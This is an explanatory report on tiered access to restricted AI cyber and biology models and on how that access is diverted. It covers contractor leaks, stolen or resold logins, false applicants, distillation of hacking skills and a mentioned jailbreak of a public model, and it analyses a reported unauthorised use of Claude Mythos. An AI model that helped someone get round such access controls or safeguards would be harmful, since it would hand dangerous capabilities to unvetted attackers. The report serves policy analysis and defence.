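# Diversion risk in tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities as the number of licensed users grows

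## What is tiered access, and what counts as diversion?

Under tiered access, the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model gives users more dangerous capabilities, or weaker safeguards, the more thoroughly it has vetted their identity, affiliation and purpose. Developers use it mostly in cybersecurity and biology, for models they judge too dangerous for general release. A restricted model is a model, or a less guarded version of one, that only approved users may use. A licensed user is a person or organisation that the developer or a government has approved. Diversion happens when restricted access, or dangerous output from it, passes from an authorised channel to someone with no authority to have it. Developers widened their programmes repeatedly during 2026, so it is important to know whether diversion grows with the number of licensed users.

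Developers base access on who the user is because they often cannot tell from a request what it is for. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type that to fix the code, and an intruder might type it to break into a system that runs the same code. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the same skill serves the security team that repairs a flaw and the attacker who exploits it. A developer that looks only at the words has to refuse both people or help both, so it infers the purpose from who is asking. Diversion makes that inference unreliable, because a request sent under a licensed user's name, such as a hospital's, may have been written by someone else.

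### Hosted access and the usual tiers

Tiered access works only if the developer keeps control of the model. Under hosted access, the model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and users send it requests over the internet without ever having a copy. Shevlane (2022) named the broader idea in *Structured Access* and compared it with a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He argued that a developer can let people use a model as a tool without giving them the file, which they could copy. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purpose and how often. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building another like it.

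Shevlane argues against the alternative of publishing some of the information and withholding the rest, because people would then know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they worried about what it might write. Anyone who found substitute code online could use the full chatbot, while everyone else couldn't use it at all. A hosted service allows finer distinctions, and Shevlane lists "tiered access for different types of actors" as one of them. His early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through a web page and a programming interface.

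Tiered access usually has three tiers. Anyone may use the public model, which has the strictest safeguards. People who prove their identity and describe their work get a version with looser safeguards. The least restricted version, or a separate model trained for offensive work, goes to a small group whom the developer invites or reviews at length. A developer's scheme for admitting people to the upper tiers is called a trusted-access programme. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI in general, with anonymous use of weak teaching models in the lowest tier and only vetted organisations in the highest. Each AI system would be rated on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating would determine the tier, so a developer could not put a dangerous model in the lowest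 tier by labelling it educational.

Anthropic tested how much a user's access tier changes what they can do with the same model. It set Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards of different tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt for a user outside the programme. Under Defense Access, the entry tier for vetted defenders, 46 attempts met a block and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, which is for professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission, no attempt met a block and the model completed 34. The test was small, but because the model was the same throughout, an outsider who borrows a Red Team login gains only the removal of the blocks, which in this test was enough to raise the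 number of completed attempts from zero to 34.

### An old word from drug and export control

Drug officials were using the word "diversion" a century ago. After the Hague opium convention of 1912, factories continued to make huge quantities of heroin lawfully, and much of it passed easily into the illicit trade, according to *Esters of Morphine* (1953), an article in a United Nations bulletin. Renborg (1964), in a history of the League of Nations' drug work, put the amount diverted between 1925 and 1929 at 100 tons or more, all of it from countries with licensed factories. Once governments had the lawful trade under control, he wrote, the remaining diversion came from thefts, forged prescriptions and a few unethical doctors. The counterparts for restricted AI models are stolen logins, false applications and licensed users who let others in.

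When licensing makers and distributors of controlled drugs under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General must consider whether the applicant maintains effective controls against diversion out of legitimate medical, scientific and industrial channels. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Diversion Control Division* page describes the agency's mission as preventing diversion while ensuring an adequate and uninterrupted supply for lawful users. The agency cannot fulfill that mission by closing pharmacies, and an AI developer that wants defenders to have its best tools similarly cannot meet its goal by withholding them from everyone.

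The closest model for a definition of diversion comes from export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, oversees exports of goods with both civil and military uses. Its guidance *“Best Practices” for Industry to Guard Against Unlawful Diversion through Transshipment Trade* (2012) defines unlawful diversion as occurring when an item meant for an authorised end-user and end-use goes to an unauthorised one instead. The Bureau adds that diversion can be inadvertent, and that it is most common in transshipment ports, partly because intermediaries play such a large role there. US officials have since begun to speak of "diversion risks" in access to AI models too.

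Both of the Bureau's additions apply to AI. A licensed user who leaves a password where a stranger can find it has diverted access without meaning to. AI also has intermediaries, meaning any party between the developer and the end user, such as a cloud platform, contractor, security vendor or reseller. For example, OpenAI offers both tiers of its current cyber programme through Amazon's cloud, as it announced in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). Shevlane saw outside companies building on a hosted model mainly as a way to narrow its use, as when a firm turns a general model into a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. Such companies can also hide the end user from the developer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes that OpenAI sees less of the user, the environment and the purpose when requests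 come through another company's platform.

OpenAI contractually forbids users of Trusted Access for Cyber from reselling their access, proxying it (forwarding other people's requests through it), embedding it in products for outsiders, or sharing it with third parties.

When drugs or machine parts are diverted, an auditor can find that stock is missing. The same check doesn't work for a diverted login, because its owner can keep using it while someone else uses it too.

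### Jailbreaks, theft and misuse by licensed users

Other failures can also lead to misuse of the same capability, and each needs a different remedy. In a jailbreak, an ordinary user words requests so that they get past the model's training or the filters around it. No licensed user is involved, and the remedy is a better safeguard. In a theft of parameters, an attacker copies the numbers that the model learned in training, which amounts to copying the model, and the remedy is computer security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, makes the same distinction. It counts restricting a model to vetted users among the defences against people who use the intended interface, and treats protecting the parameters as a separate task.

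Misuse by a licensed user acting alone is closer to diversion. When a vetted tester attacks a company without its permission, the person the developer approved does the harm, and nobody else gains access. OpenAI forbids sharing access and testing other people's systems without authorisation in a single sentence of its rules, and a developer may well punish both in the same way, but they call for different precautions. Stricter checks on applicants might have caught the rogue tester, but they would do little to prevent diversion when someone steals an honest tester's laptop.

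Some cases are borderline. Export officials sometimes count a change of end-use as diversion even when the goods stay with the approved buyer, which would include the rogue tester. For AI access, it is simpler to ask only whether someone unauthorised got something. By that test, a stolen login is diversion as well as theft, and a login borrowed by a well-meaning colleague is also diversion, though probably harmless. An applicant who wins approval under a borrowed identity is harder to classify, because access formally never left the approved account. But the person using the account is not the person the developer vetted, which is what makes diversion dangerous, so it makes sense to count the case as both diversion and a failure of vetting.

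Diversion is also hard to define for a model's output, because security firms are in the business of giving findings to clients. Under the rules in *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page for applicants, a firm may seek approval for a managed service in which its own staff run the model and customers receive only deliverables that those staff have reviewed. Customers may not prompt the model or see its raw output. A firm that serves customers without this approval violates the programme's terms, even if an approved firm could have delivered the same report.

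Taking a model's output can even amount to stealing the model. Shevlane describes model stealing, in which a user trains a new model on the answers of the old one. Someone who did this through a diverted account would keep a partial copy even if the developer cut off the account.

### What a developer can take back

Revocation is the withdrawal of access from a user, an account or a key, and it is a large part of the benefit of hosting a model. A developer can disable a diverted login so that the unauthorized user can no longer run the model, but only after discovering the diversion.

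Toh and Jain note that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit its rate, cut users off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and retire the model after release. The developer can do none of this once someone has stolen the parameters and is running a copy on their own machine. Whoever has the copy can also remove the model's safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment on Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters people can download and run themselves), in which researchers undid the safety training for less than $200 of computing.

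Output that has already been handed over cannot be recalled either, though losing it is much less serious than losing the model. As Shevlane points out about information in general, the giver cannot take it back and the recipient can easily pass it on. Suppose a stranger uses a diverted login for one afternoon and obtains a working exploit for a flaw in hospital software. The developer closes the login that evening, but the exploit still works, and the stranger can sell it to ten other people. It loses its value only when the supplier fixes the flaw and the hospitals install the fix. For a dangerous laboratory protocol, there may be no fix. Revoking access does stop the stranger from getting another exploit, or help if the first one fails. How much harm this prevents depends on how long the diversion has already lasted and what the stranger asked for in that time.

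### One licensed user, 45 access points

An access point is any account, seat, key or computing environment through which someone can reach a restricted model. Licensed users and access points are easy to confuse, but their numbers can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical security firm with 40 staff, two contractors and one cloud account might apply to Anthropic's programme under the rules of late 2026.

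Say the firm subscribes to a Team plan and is granted Defense Access. On that plan, the access turns on automatically for every user, and the firm cannot limit it to some of them. If all 40 employees have seats, the bookkeeper can use the model with the same loosened safeguards as the malware analyst. The two contractors also need seats for their work, which brings the total to 42. The firm also links its cloud account (Anthropic allows up to ten for some providers) and runs three automated jobs there, each with its own credentials for calling the model. Anthropic's approval of one organisation then covers 45 access points.

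Anthropic checks the organisation and the person who fills in the application. The firm's administrator chooses everyone else, and can add people later without applying again. Much of the security also depends on the firm's own attestations that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its keys at least every seven days. If it does replace them that often, a key leaked by one of the automated jobs will work for a week at most. A contractor's seat doesn't expire, so if nobody removes it when the contract ends, the contractor can still use it while working for the next client.

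The same firm could have far fewer access points under Red Team Access. It would have to use a different kind of account, where an administrator adds people one by one, up to a limit of 75, and may add only members of the team named in the application. Anthropic also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, and it requires API keys to be switched off on its own developer platform. It tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for itself, so the contractors would probably not be included. Administrators count as seats even if they do no testing, so with eight testers and three administrators the firm would have 11 access points on that platform, each giving access to a more dangerous tier.

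A programme with 1,000 licensed firms like this one might therefore have 11,000 or 45,000 access points with the same number of licences.

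## Who has access to restricted models now, and on what terms?

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. Anthropic began in April with about 50 organisations. Now a freelance bug hunter with a passport, a phone and a paid subscription can apply to use Anthropic's most capable models with looser safeguards, and can expect an answer in about two days. OpenAI planned from the spring to admit large numbers of individuals, but it now reserves the least guarded versions of its newest models for organisations.

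### Anthropic: from 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, to organisations whose software much of the world depends on. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had already found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, in over 15 countries. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and said Anthropic would not name the new partners. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according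 to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

In the June announcement, Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers (people who look after open-source software) will likely need the most advanced cyber tools, but it did not promise to license them all. It hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse, which to its knowledge no developer had yet built. If such safeguards arrive, many of those users may never need a licence. Otherwise, to meet that need, Anthropic would have to license about a thousand times as many users as it had in June.

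In August, Anthropic tried to reach more defenders without giving them direct access to Claude Mythos 5. It said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can instruct the model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they only receive a patch or an alert. Enterprise customers can therefore have Mythos 5 scan their own code through Claude Security, and Anthropic is working with security vendors to build the model into their tools in the same way. Someone who stole a Claude Security login could not use the scanner to request an exploit, but might still find a list of unfixed flaws in the victim's software.

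Direct access widened in October, when Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and included Mythos in all of them. Before that, the programme had a single tier, which loosened safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic now offers Defense Access to security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and independent researchers. Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants must describe their security work. An individual's approval covers only that person, but an approved organisation can add any number of users unless Anthropic sets a limit.

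A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with one proof of skill or standing in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. A small firm without such proof can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers, and each organisation can have at most 25 users. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for this tier. Members of Project Glasswing move into it and need no new approval for current models.

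An earlier October version of the help page listed reasons an organisation might not get access. Anthropic named the risks that capabilities "could be diverted" and that someone could compel access. It also took a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The current page omits the list, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has dropped these considerations or only stopped publishing them.

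Anthropic approves each managed service separately, and it now also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Earlier in October it was not reviewing any products. It forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees violations. Its help page does not cover who pays for any harm.

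Anthropic requires data retention by default so that it can look for misuse. Its early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, stated that the programme did not admit customers with zero data retention, meaning that the developer does not store their requests and answers. Customers that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models can now use the programme internally without retention. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, only these exempt customers can join, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of automated warnings that Anthropic otherwise requires.

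From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys, which are strings of characters that let a program call the model and work for anyone who holds them. It will also require phishing-resistant logins, which a fake website cannot capture. The hypothetical firm with 45 access points could still give all 42 people a seat, but it would have to move its three automated jobs to another kind of credential.

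### OpenAI: broad entry, narrower upper tiers

OpenAI revealed Trusted Access for Cyber in February. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*, it designed the programme to automate identity checks, so that safeguards would get in the way of security work less often, and to partner with a limited set of organisations. In April it announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and reserved a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tier. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rollout to about 40 organisations, though Anthropic's own count is slightly higher. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

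In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named its first participants, 17 organisations that were all financial firms or technology and security companies. It said it had also given the model to US and British government testers. At the end of April it promised to extend the programme to federal, state and local government.

OpenAI later made the programme part of Daybreak, its suite of security products, and in August it introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including exploit development. OpenAI tested internally how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it reported that its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of the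 requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. A stolen Red login would therefore give an attacker a great deal of help with such requests, while a stolen Blue login would add almost none. However, the test measured only whether the models would comply, and Blue also unblocks less extreme work that could help an intruder.

OpenAI has since restricted more of its capability to Red. Under its current rules, the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, and only Red users can get reduced refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires a further approval and a security setup that OpenAI verifies. For API use, the setup includes a list of the internet addresses that may send requests. Access for individuals has also narrowed. In August, OpenAI described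 both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red as an exception. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a physical security key.

The tiers are less separate within an organisation. Red approval for a workspace can also give its Blue users reduced refusals that Blue alone would not unlock on some models, including GPT-6 Astra. One approval can therefore make the logins of people outside the Red group more valuable. However, Daybreak is off by default. An administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also switch it on.

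Before approving anyone for Daybreak, OpenAI may ask about the applicant's security capabilities, intended work and verification details. A purchase does not guarantee approval. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these checks will not prevent all misuse. Customers may not give outsiders access to Daybreak, but approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products through a separate partner programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

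### What OpenAI's customers sign

Organisations that joined under the programme's earlier name had to accept OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which places much of the cost of diversion on the customer. OpenAI may have revised the terms since renaming the programme Daybreak.

The addendum covers the organisation's identifier, its API keys and the user accounts that OpenAI has approved. Only the customer's own personnel with a valid need may use these credentials, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. The ban on sharing also covers the capabilities the credentials give access to, unless OpenAI consents in writing, so a firm that entered outsiders' requests for a fee would break it even if it kept its passwords secret.

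The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials. It must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use. It must also keep the information in its application up to date, because false or outdated information counts as a material breach. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, demand more documents or go to court.

The most severe term is an indemnity, which requires the customer to pay any damages and reasonable attorneys' fees that OpenAI owes to a third party because of "any use" of the credentials that violates the addendum. The general services agreement caps what a customer can owe, but OpenAI has excluded this indemnity from the cap. Suppose an employee of a small testing firm lends her login to a friend, who uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues OpenAI and wins, the firm must pay the damages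 and reasonable attorneys' fees.

It is less clear whether a customer owes the money if its credentials are stolen. The words "any use" are not limited to use by the customer, and the customer has accepted responsibility for all activity under its credentials, so OpenAI could seek the money even from a customer that had taken reasonable care. The customer might reply that a thief never signed the addendum and so cannot violate it, and a court would have to decide.

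Unlimited liability gives customers a good reason to guard their logins. It probably motivates a bank more than a five-person consultancy, which would go bankrupt long before it could cover the damage from a hospital shutdown. It could also tempt a firm to hide a leak it thinks nobody will trace, although hiding it is another breach and gives the intruder more time to do damage for which the firm is liable.

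OpenAI exempts government bodies from the indemnity if the law prohibits them from agreeing to it. A private contractor that signs as the customer is not exempt, even if it works for an agency. Under additional terms for government access, contractors and security vendors may use the model only for government work that OpenAI has approved. They may not use it to protect their own offices or develop products.

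The addendum does not cover data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. Customers that have zero data retention must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

### Google: the Fairwind Program

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), Four Flynn announced more than 650 participating partners and said that governments, critical infrastructure operators and major technology platforms would come first. They received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised model, and CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws in code.

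On 30 September, Google added a much more general model, Gemini 4 Argon. It was Google's most powerful model at the time, and the company withheld it from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Vetted defenders could use it without guardrails (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Google planned to give paying API customers and Ultra subscribers access next, but had set no date for a public release (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). The restriction on Argon was thus meant to give defenders a head start. After a wider release, approval would matter mainly for the version without guardrails.

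Google checks the organisation more closely than its individual staff. Google DeepMind says on its *Fairwind Program* page that it runs background checks on applicants' security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must authenticate each user with phishing-resistant logins and track how employees use the model. Permitted work includes authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, for defence or academic research. Partners may not share, redistribute or sell access.

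### Biology: institutions only

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's restricted model for the life sciences, helps with tasks such as planning experiments and analysing genetic sequences. At launch, OpenAI limited it to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, including Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. OpenAI later widened access, and CFOtech reports that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk now uses the model. The criteria for the wider group were research with public benefit, governance and safety oversight, and controlled access.

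Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement can apply for GPT-Rosalind, and academic labs at US universities have their own route. In *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI says that only approved users get access, and that buying a subscription or joining a workspace does not automatically provide it. This is stricter than Anthropic's Defense Access, which everyone on a Team plan gets automatically. OpenAI also has a separate tier for biologists who do not need Rosalind, which lets vetted organisations use its general models for legitimate life-science work.

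Anthropic's cyber programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place in every tier, so an outsider who obtained a Red Team login would still face the ordinary restrictions on dangerous biology.

### What the published numbers count

| Date in 2026 | Programme | Published figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Project Glasswing | Roughly 50 | Organisations | Anthropic |
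| April | Trusted Access for Cyber | Thousands, plus hundreds | Individuals and security teams that OpenAI planned to admit | Axios |
| 16 April | Trusted Access for Cyber | 17 | Organisations named by OpenAI, excluding government testers | OpenAI |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing | About 150 more, about 200 in all | Organisations | Bloomberg Government |
| 2 June | None | Hundreds of thousands | Organisations, researchers and maintainers likely to need advanced cyber tools | Anthropic |
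| 9 June | Access to Mythos | More than 200 | Companies and governments | Axios |
| 2 September | Fairwind Program | More than 650 | Partners | Flynn |

Project Glasswing quadrupled in two months, and Google announced more than three times as many partners on Fairwind's first day. These figures may omit the largest groups. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people and teams it admitted after April, and Anthropic gives no enrolment total on its help page for the Cyber Verification Program, which has accepted individuals for its Mythos models since October. The rows also can't be added together to get a number of licensed users, because some companies appear in more than one. Cisco and Cloudflare, for instance, both belong to Project Glasswing and appear on OpenAI's list, and each has a separate set of logins for each developer's models.

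None of the figures is a count of access points. Anthropic's limits allow a rough estimate for Glasswing. If 200 members each filled the 25 seats available under Specialized Access, 5,000 people would have seats, not counting any access the members keep under their older terms. An estimate for Fairwind would require the size of the security teams at more than 650 partners.

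## How has restricted access leaked so far?

In the best-supported leak of a restricted model, a small online group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, and used it for two weeks before the press reported it. Someone with knowledge of the group showed journalists the model working, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Project Glasswing had only about 50 partners in April, and the group apparently got in through a vendor that was not one of them. Two other claims have much weaker evidence. In June, one unnamed person said US officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and sellers on a criminal forum have advertised access to it.

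### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a group was using the model without authorization. It relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. According to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), that person also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased AI models.

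The group seems to have combined an insider's access with outside knowledge. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, writes that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed where the model was, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the contractor's own credentials. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) more cautiously reports only that someone employed at the contractor appears to have helped. All three retell Bloomberg's account, so their agreement on the outline doesn't make it more certain. It is unclear which version is right. If the contractor's employee knowingly let friends in, the vendor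 trusted the wrong person, and if the others needed only a borrowed login and a good guess, the vendor's environment was also poorly secured.

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It uses a small number of such vendors to help develop its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it had so far detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. But it said this a day after Bloomberg's story, when the investigation can't have got far, and it did not say outright that the access had happened. A breach confined to the vendor's environment is also only partly reassuring, because someone with a working login to Mythos there can use the model without entering Anthropic's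 own systems.

The group reportedly used Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, to build simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group kept to harmless tasks to avoid being noticed. This account seems to come from Bloomberg's source, who may have wanted the group to look harmless. If it is true, a filter for dangerous requests would not have flagged the group's requests, and Anthropic could have caught the group only by noticing that unauthorized people were using the model.

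The access lasted at least 14 days, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had it. A hostile group could have developed exploits in that time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left Mythos searching overnight for flaws that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, and had working exploits by morning. Anthropic's statement referred only to "a report", so the company may have learned of the leak from journalists, although it could have known earlier and kept quiet.

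Some commentators concluded that foreign governments must have Mythos too. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies hadn't. Unlike a random forum, the group had a member on a contractor's staff. But intelligence services also recruit insiders, so the leak makes state access more plausible, though it doesn't show that any state got in.

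### The alleged Chinese access

In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had restricted Mythos partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used it. His source was one person familiar with the matter. He could not establish which organisation was involved, how it had reached the model or how the White House had found out.

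The White House and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, did not immediately respond to Albergotti's questions. Sacks had given a different explanation in public that day, saying the government acted because someone had found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to everyone with guardrails against hacking. Such a jailbreak would not be diversion, because the model was already public. The two explanations could both be true, since Albergotti's source called the suspicion only part of the reason.

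Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. This doesn't settle whether the access took place, but it counts slightly against the allegation, because officials who were confident of it would have had good reason to ask Anthropic to search its logs. However, they might have kept quiet to protect an intelligence source.

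One reason a Chinese group might want access to Mythos is to train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes covert distillation campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. All of them targeted publicly available models, and Anthropic had observed no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. Large-scale copying of Mythos therefore looks unlikely. A group that wanted only a few exploits would have needed far fewer requests, so Anthropic could more easily have missed it.

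### Adverts for Mythos

*Weaponized AI* (2026), which the security company Trellix published on 12 August according to ITmedia (2026), says that several threads on the forum Cracked confirm an active resale market for access to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6. At least one thread included a referral scheme for people who supply session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in to an account.

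These sellers may not have been offering a restricted model. Trellix names Mythos in its text but Fable 5 in the caption of its forum screenshot, and any paying customer could use Fable 5. "GPT-5.6" could also mean OpenAI's general model rather than the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Even a seller who plainly offers Mythos may not have it. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), an article on research by the identity company Okta, warns that resellers may attract customers with a frontier model and then deliver a cheaper, weaker one. Customers may be unable to tell. Anthropic caught the Chinese lab Moonshot doing the reverse. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude while the customers thought Moonshot's own model, Kimi, was answering. Someone who pays for Mythos and gets good code back can't easily rule out that an ordinary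 Claude model wrote it. The seller could also take the money and deliver nothing, or could have lost access before posting the advert.

Trellix's evidence for the Mythos trade is the sellers' threads. Stronger evidence would be a test purchase, especially if the buyer set tasks that the public models refuse or fail, or developer logs that traced the seller's traffic to a licensed account. Okta looked more closely at two working resellers, Poison Claude and Ecomagent, which had roughly 880 and 970 users. The Hacker News lists Opus, Sonnet and OpenAI's Codex among the models they offered, but does not mention Mythos. The adverts do show that sellers expect people to pay for Mythos, which gives anyone with a real login a reason to sell it.

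### What the developers have disclosed

The same September publication, Anthropic's main disclosure on misuse, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion and fraud. The hackers in these cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The only reported case that involved either model was a distillation attempt by Zhipu, another Chinese lab, which tried to extract Fable's hacking skills. Zhipu gave up when the safeguards got in the way and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model.

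This is good news about harm, but it is less informative about diversion. If the April group really only built websites, it wouldn't count as malicious, so a search for malicious activity could find nothing even while unauthorized people were using the model. The period also ended before October, when Anthropic opened Mythos to individual applicants.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed a case in which someone stole or lent out a vetted user's account. OpenAI has published its precautions, though. According to its *Advanced Account Security*, stronger logins first became compulsory on 1 June, for members of its cyber programme who used the most permissive cyber models. Organisations could instead attest that their staff already logged in by a method that resists phishing. Individual members of the programme now need security keys. OpenAI evidently takes account theft seriously,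 but these precautions aren't evidence that a theft has occurred.

### The routes

Most leak routes have no well-supported example involving a restricted model. All of them except the contractor route have a comparable case involving an ordinary model.

| Route | Restricted models | Evidence | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | One unnamed source, with documents and a live demonstration; Anthropic confirmed an investigation | Less needed, since the public can sign up |
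| Shared or stolen credentials | Possibly the same leak | The Decoder's version of Bloomberg's story | Criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks |
| False applicant | No disclosed case | None | The operator of a banned platform returned under new identities |
| Resale | Adverts for Mythos | Adverts only | Resellers with hundreds of users |
| Passed-on output | No disclosed case | None | A Chinese lab bought records of other people's sessions |
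| Unknown | China-linked access to Mythos, alleged in June 2026 | One unnamed source | |

The API key in the second row was stolen by criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took a victim's AI keys from its software suppliers, then used one to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The victim could have lost the key even if its own computers were perfectly secure. A licensed user whose suppliers hold its keys to a restricted model runs the same risk. People also buy and sell session cookies for ordinary Claude subscriptions. Trellix found a buyer who paid between $0.50 and $35 for each cookie, depending on the plan and remaining quota. Some individual subscribers have had Mythos access since October, so someone who buys cookies in bulk could get a vetted defender's session by accident.

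The false applicants found so far were using models that require little or no vetting. In May, Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new names. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its owner. Neither had to pass the identity checks of a trusted-access programme, so these cases show that people are willing to lie about who they are, but not how often they would pass those checks.

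Resale differs from the other routes because a seller must first get access some other way, whether through theft, a false application or a licence. A confirmed sale of Mythos would therefore mean that a leak or breach of terms had already happened.

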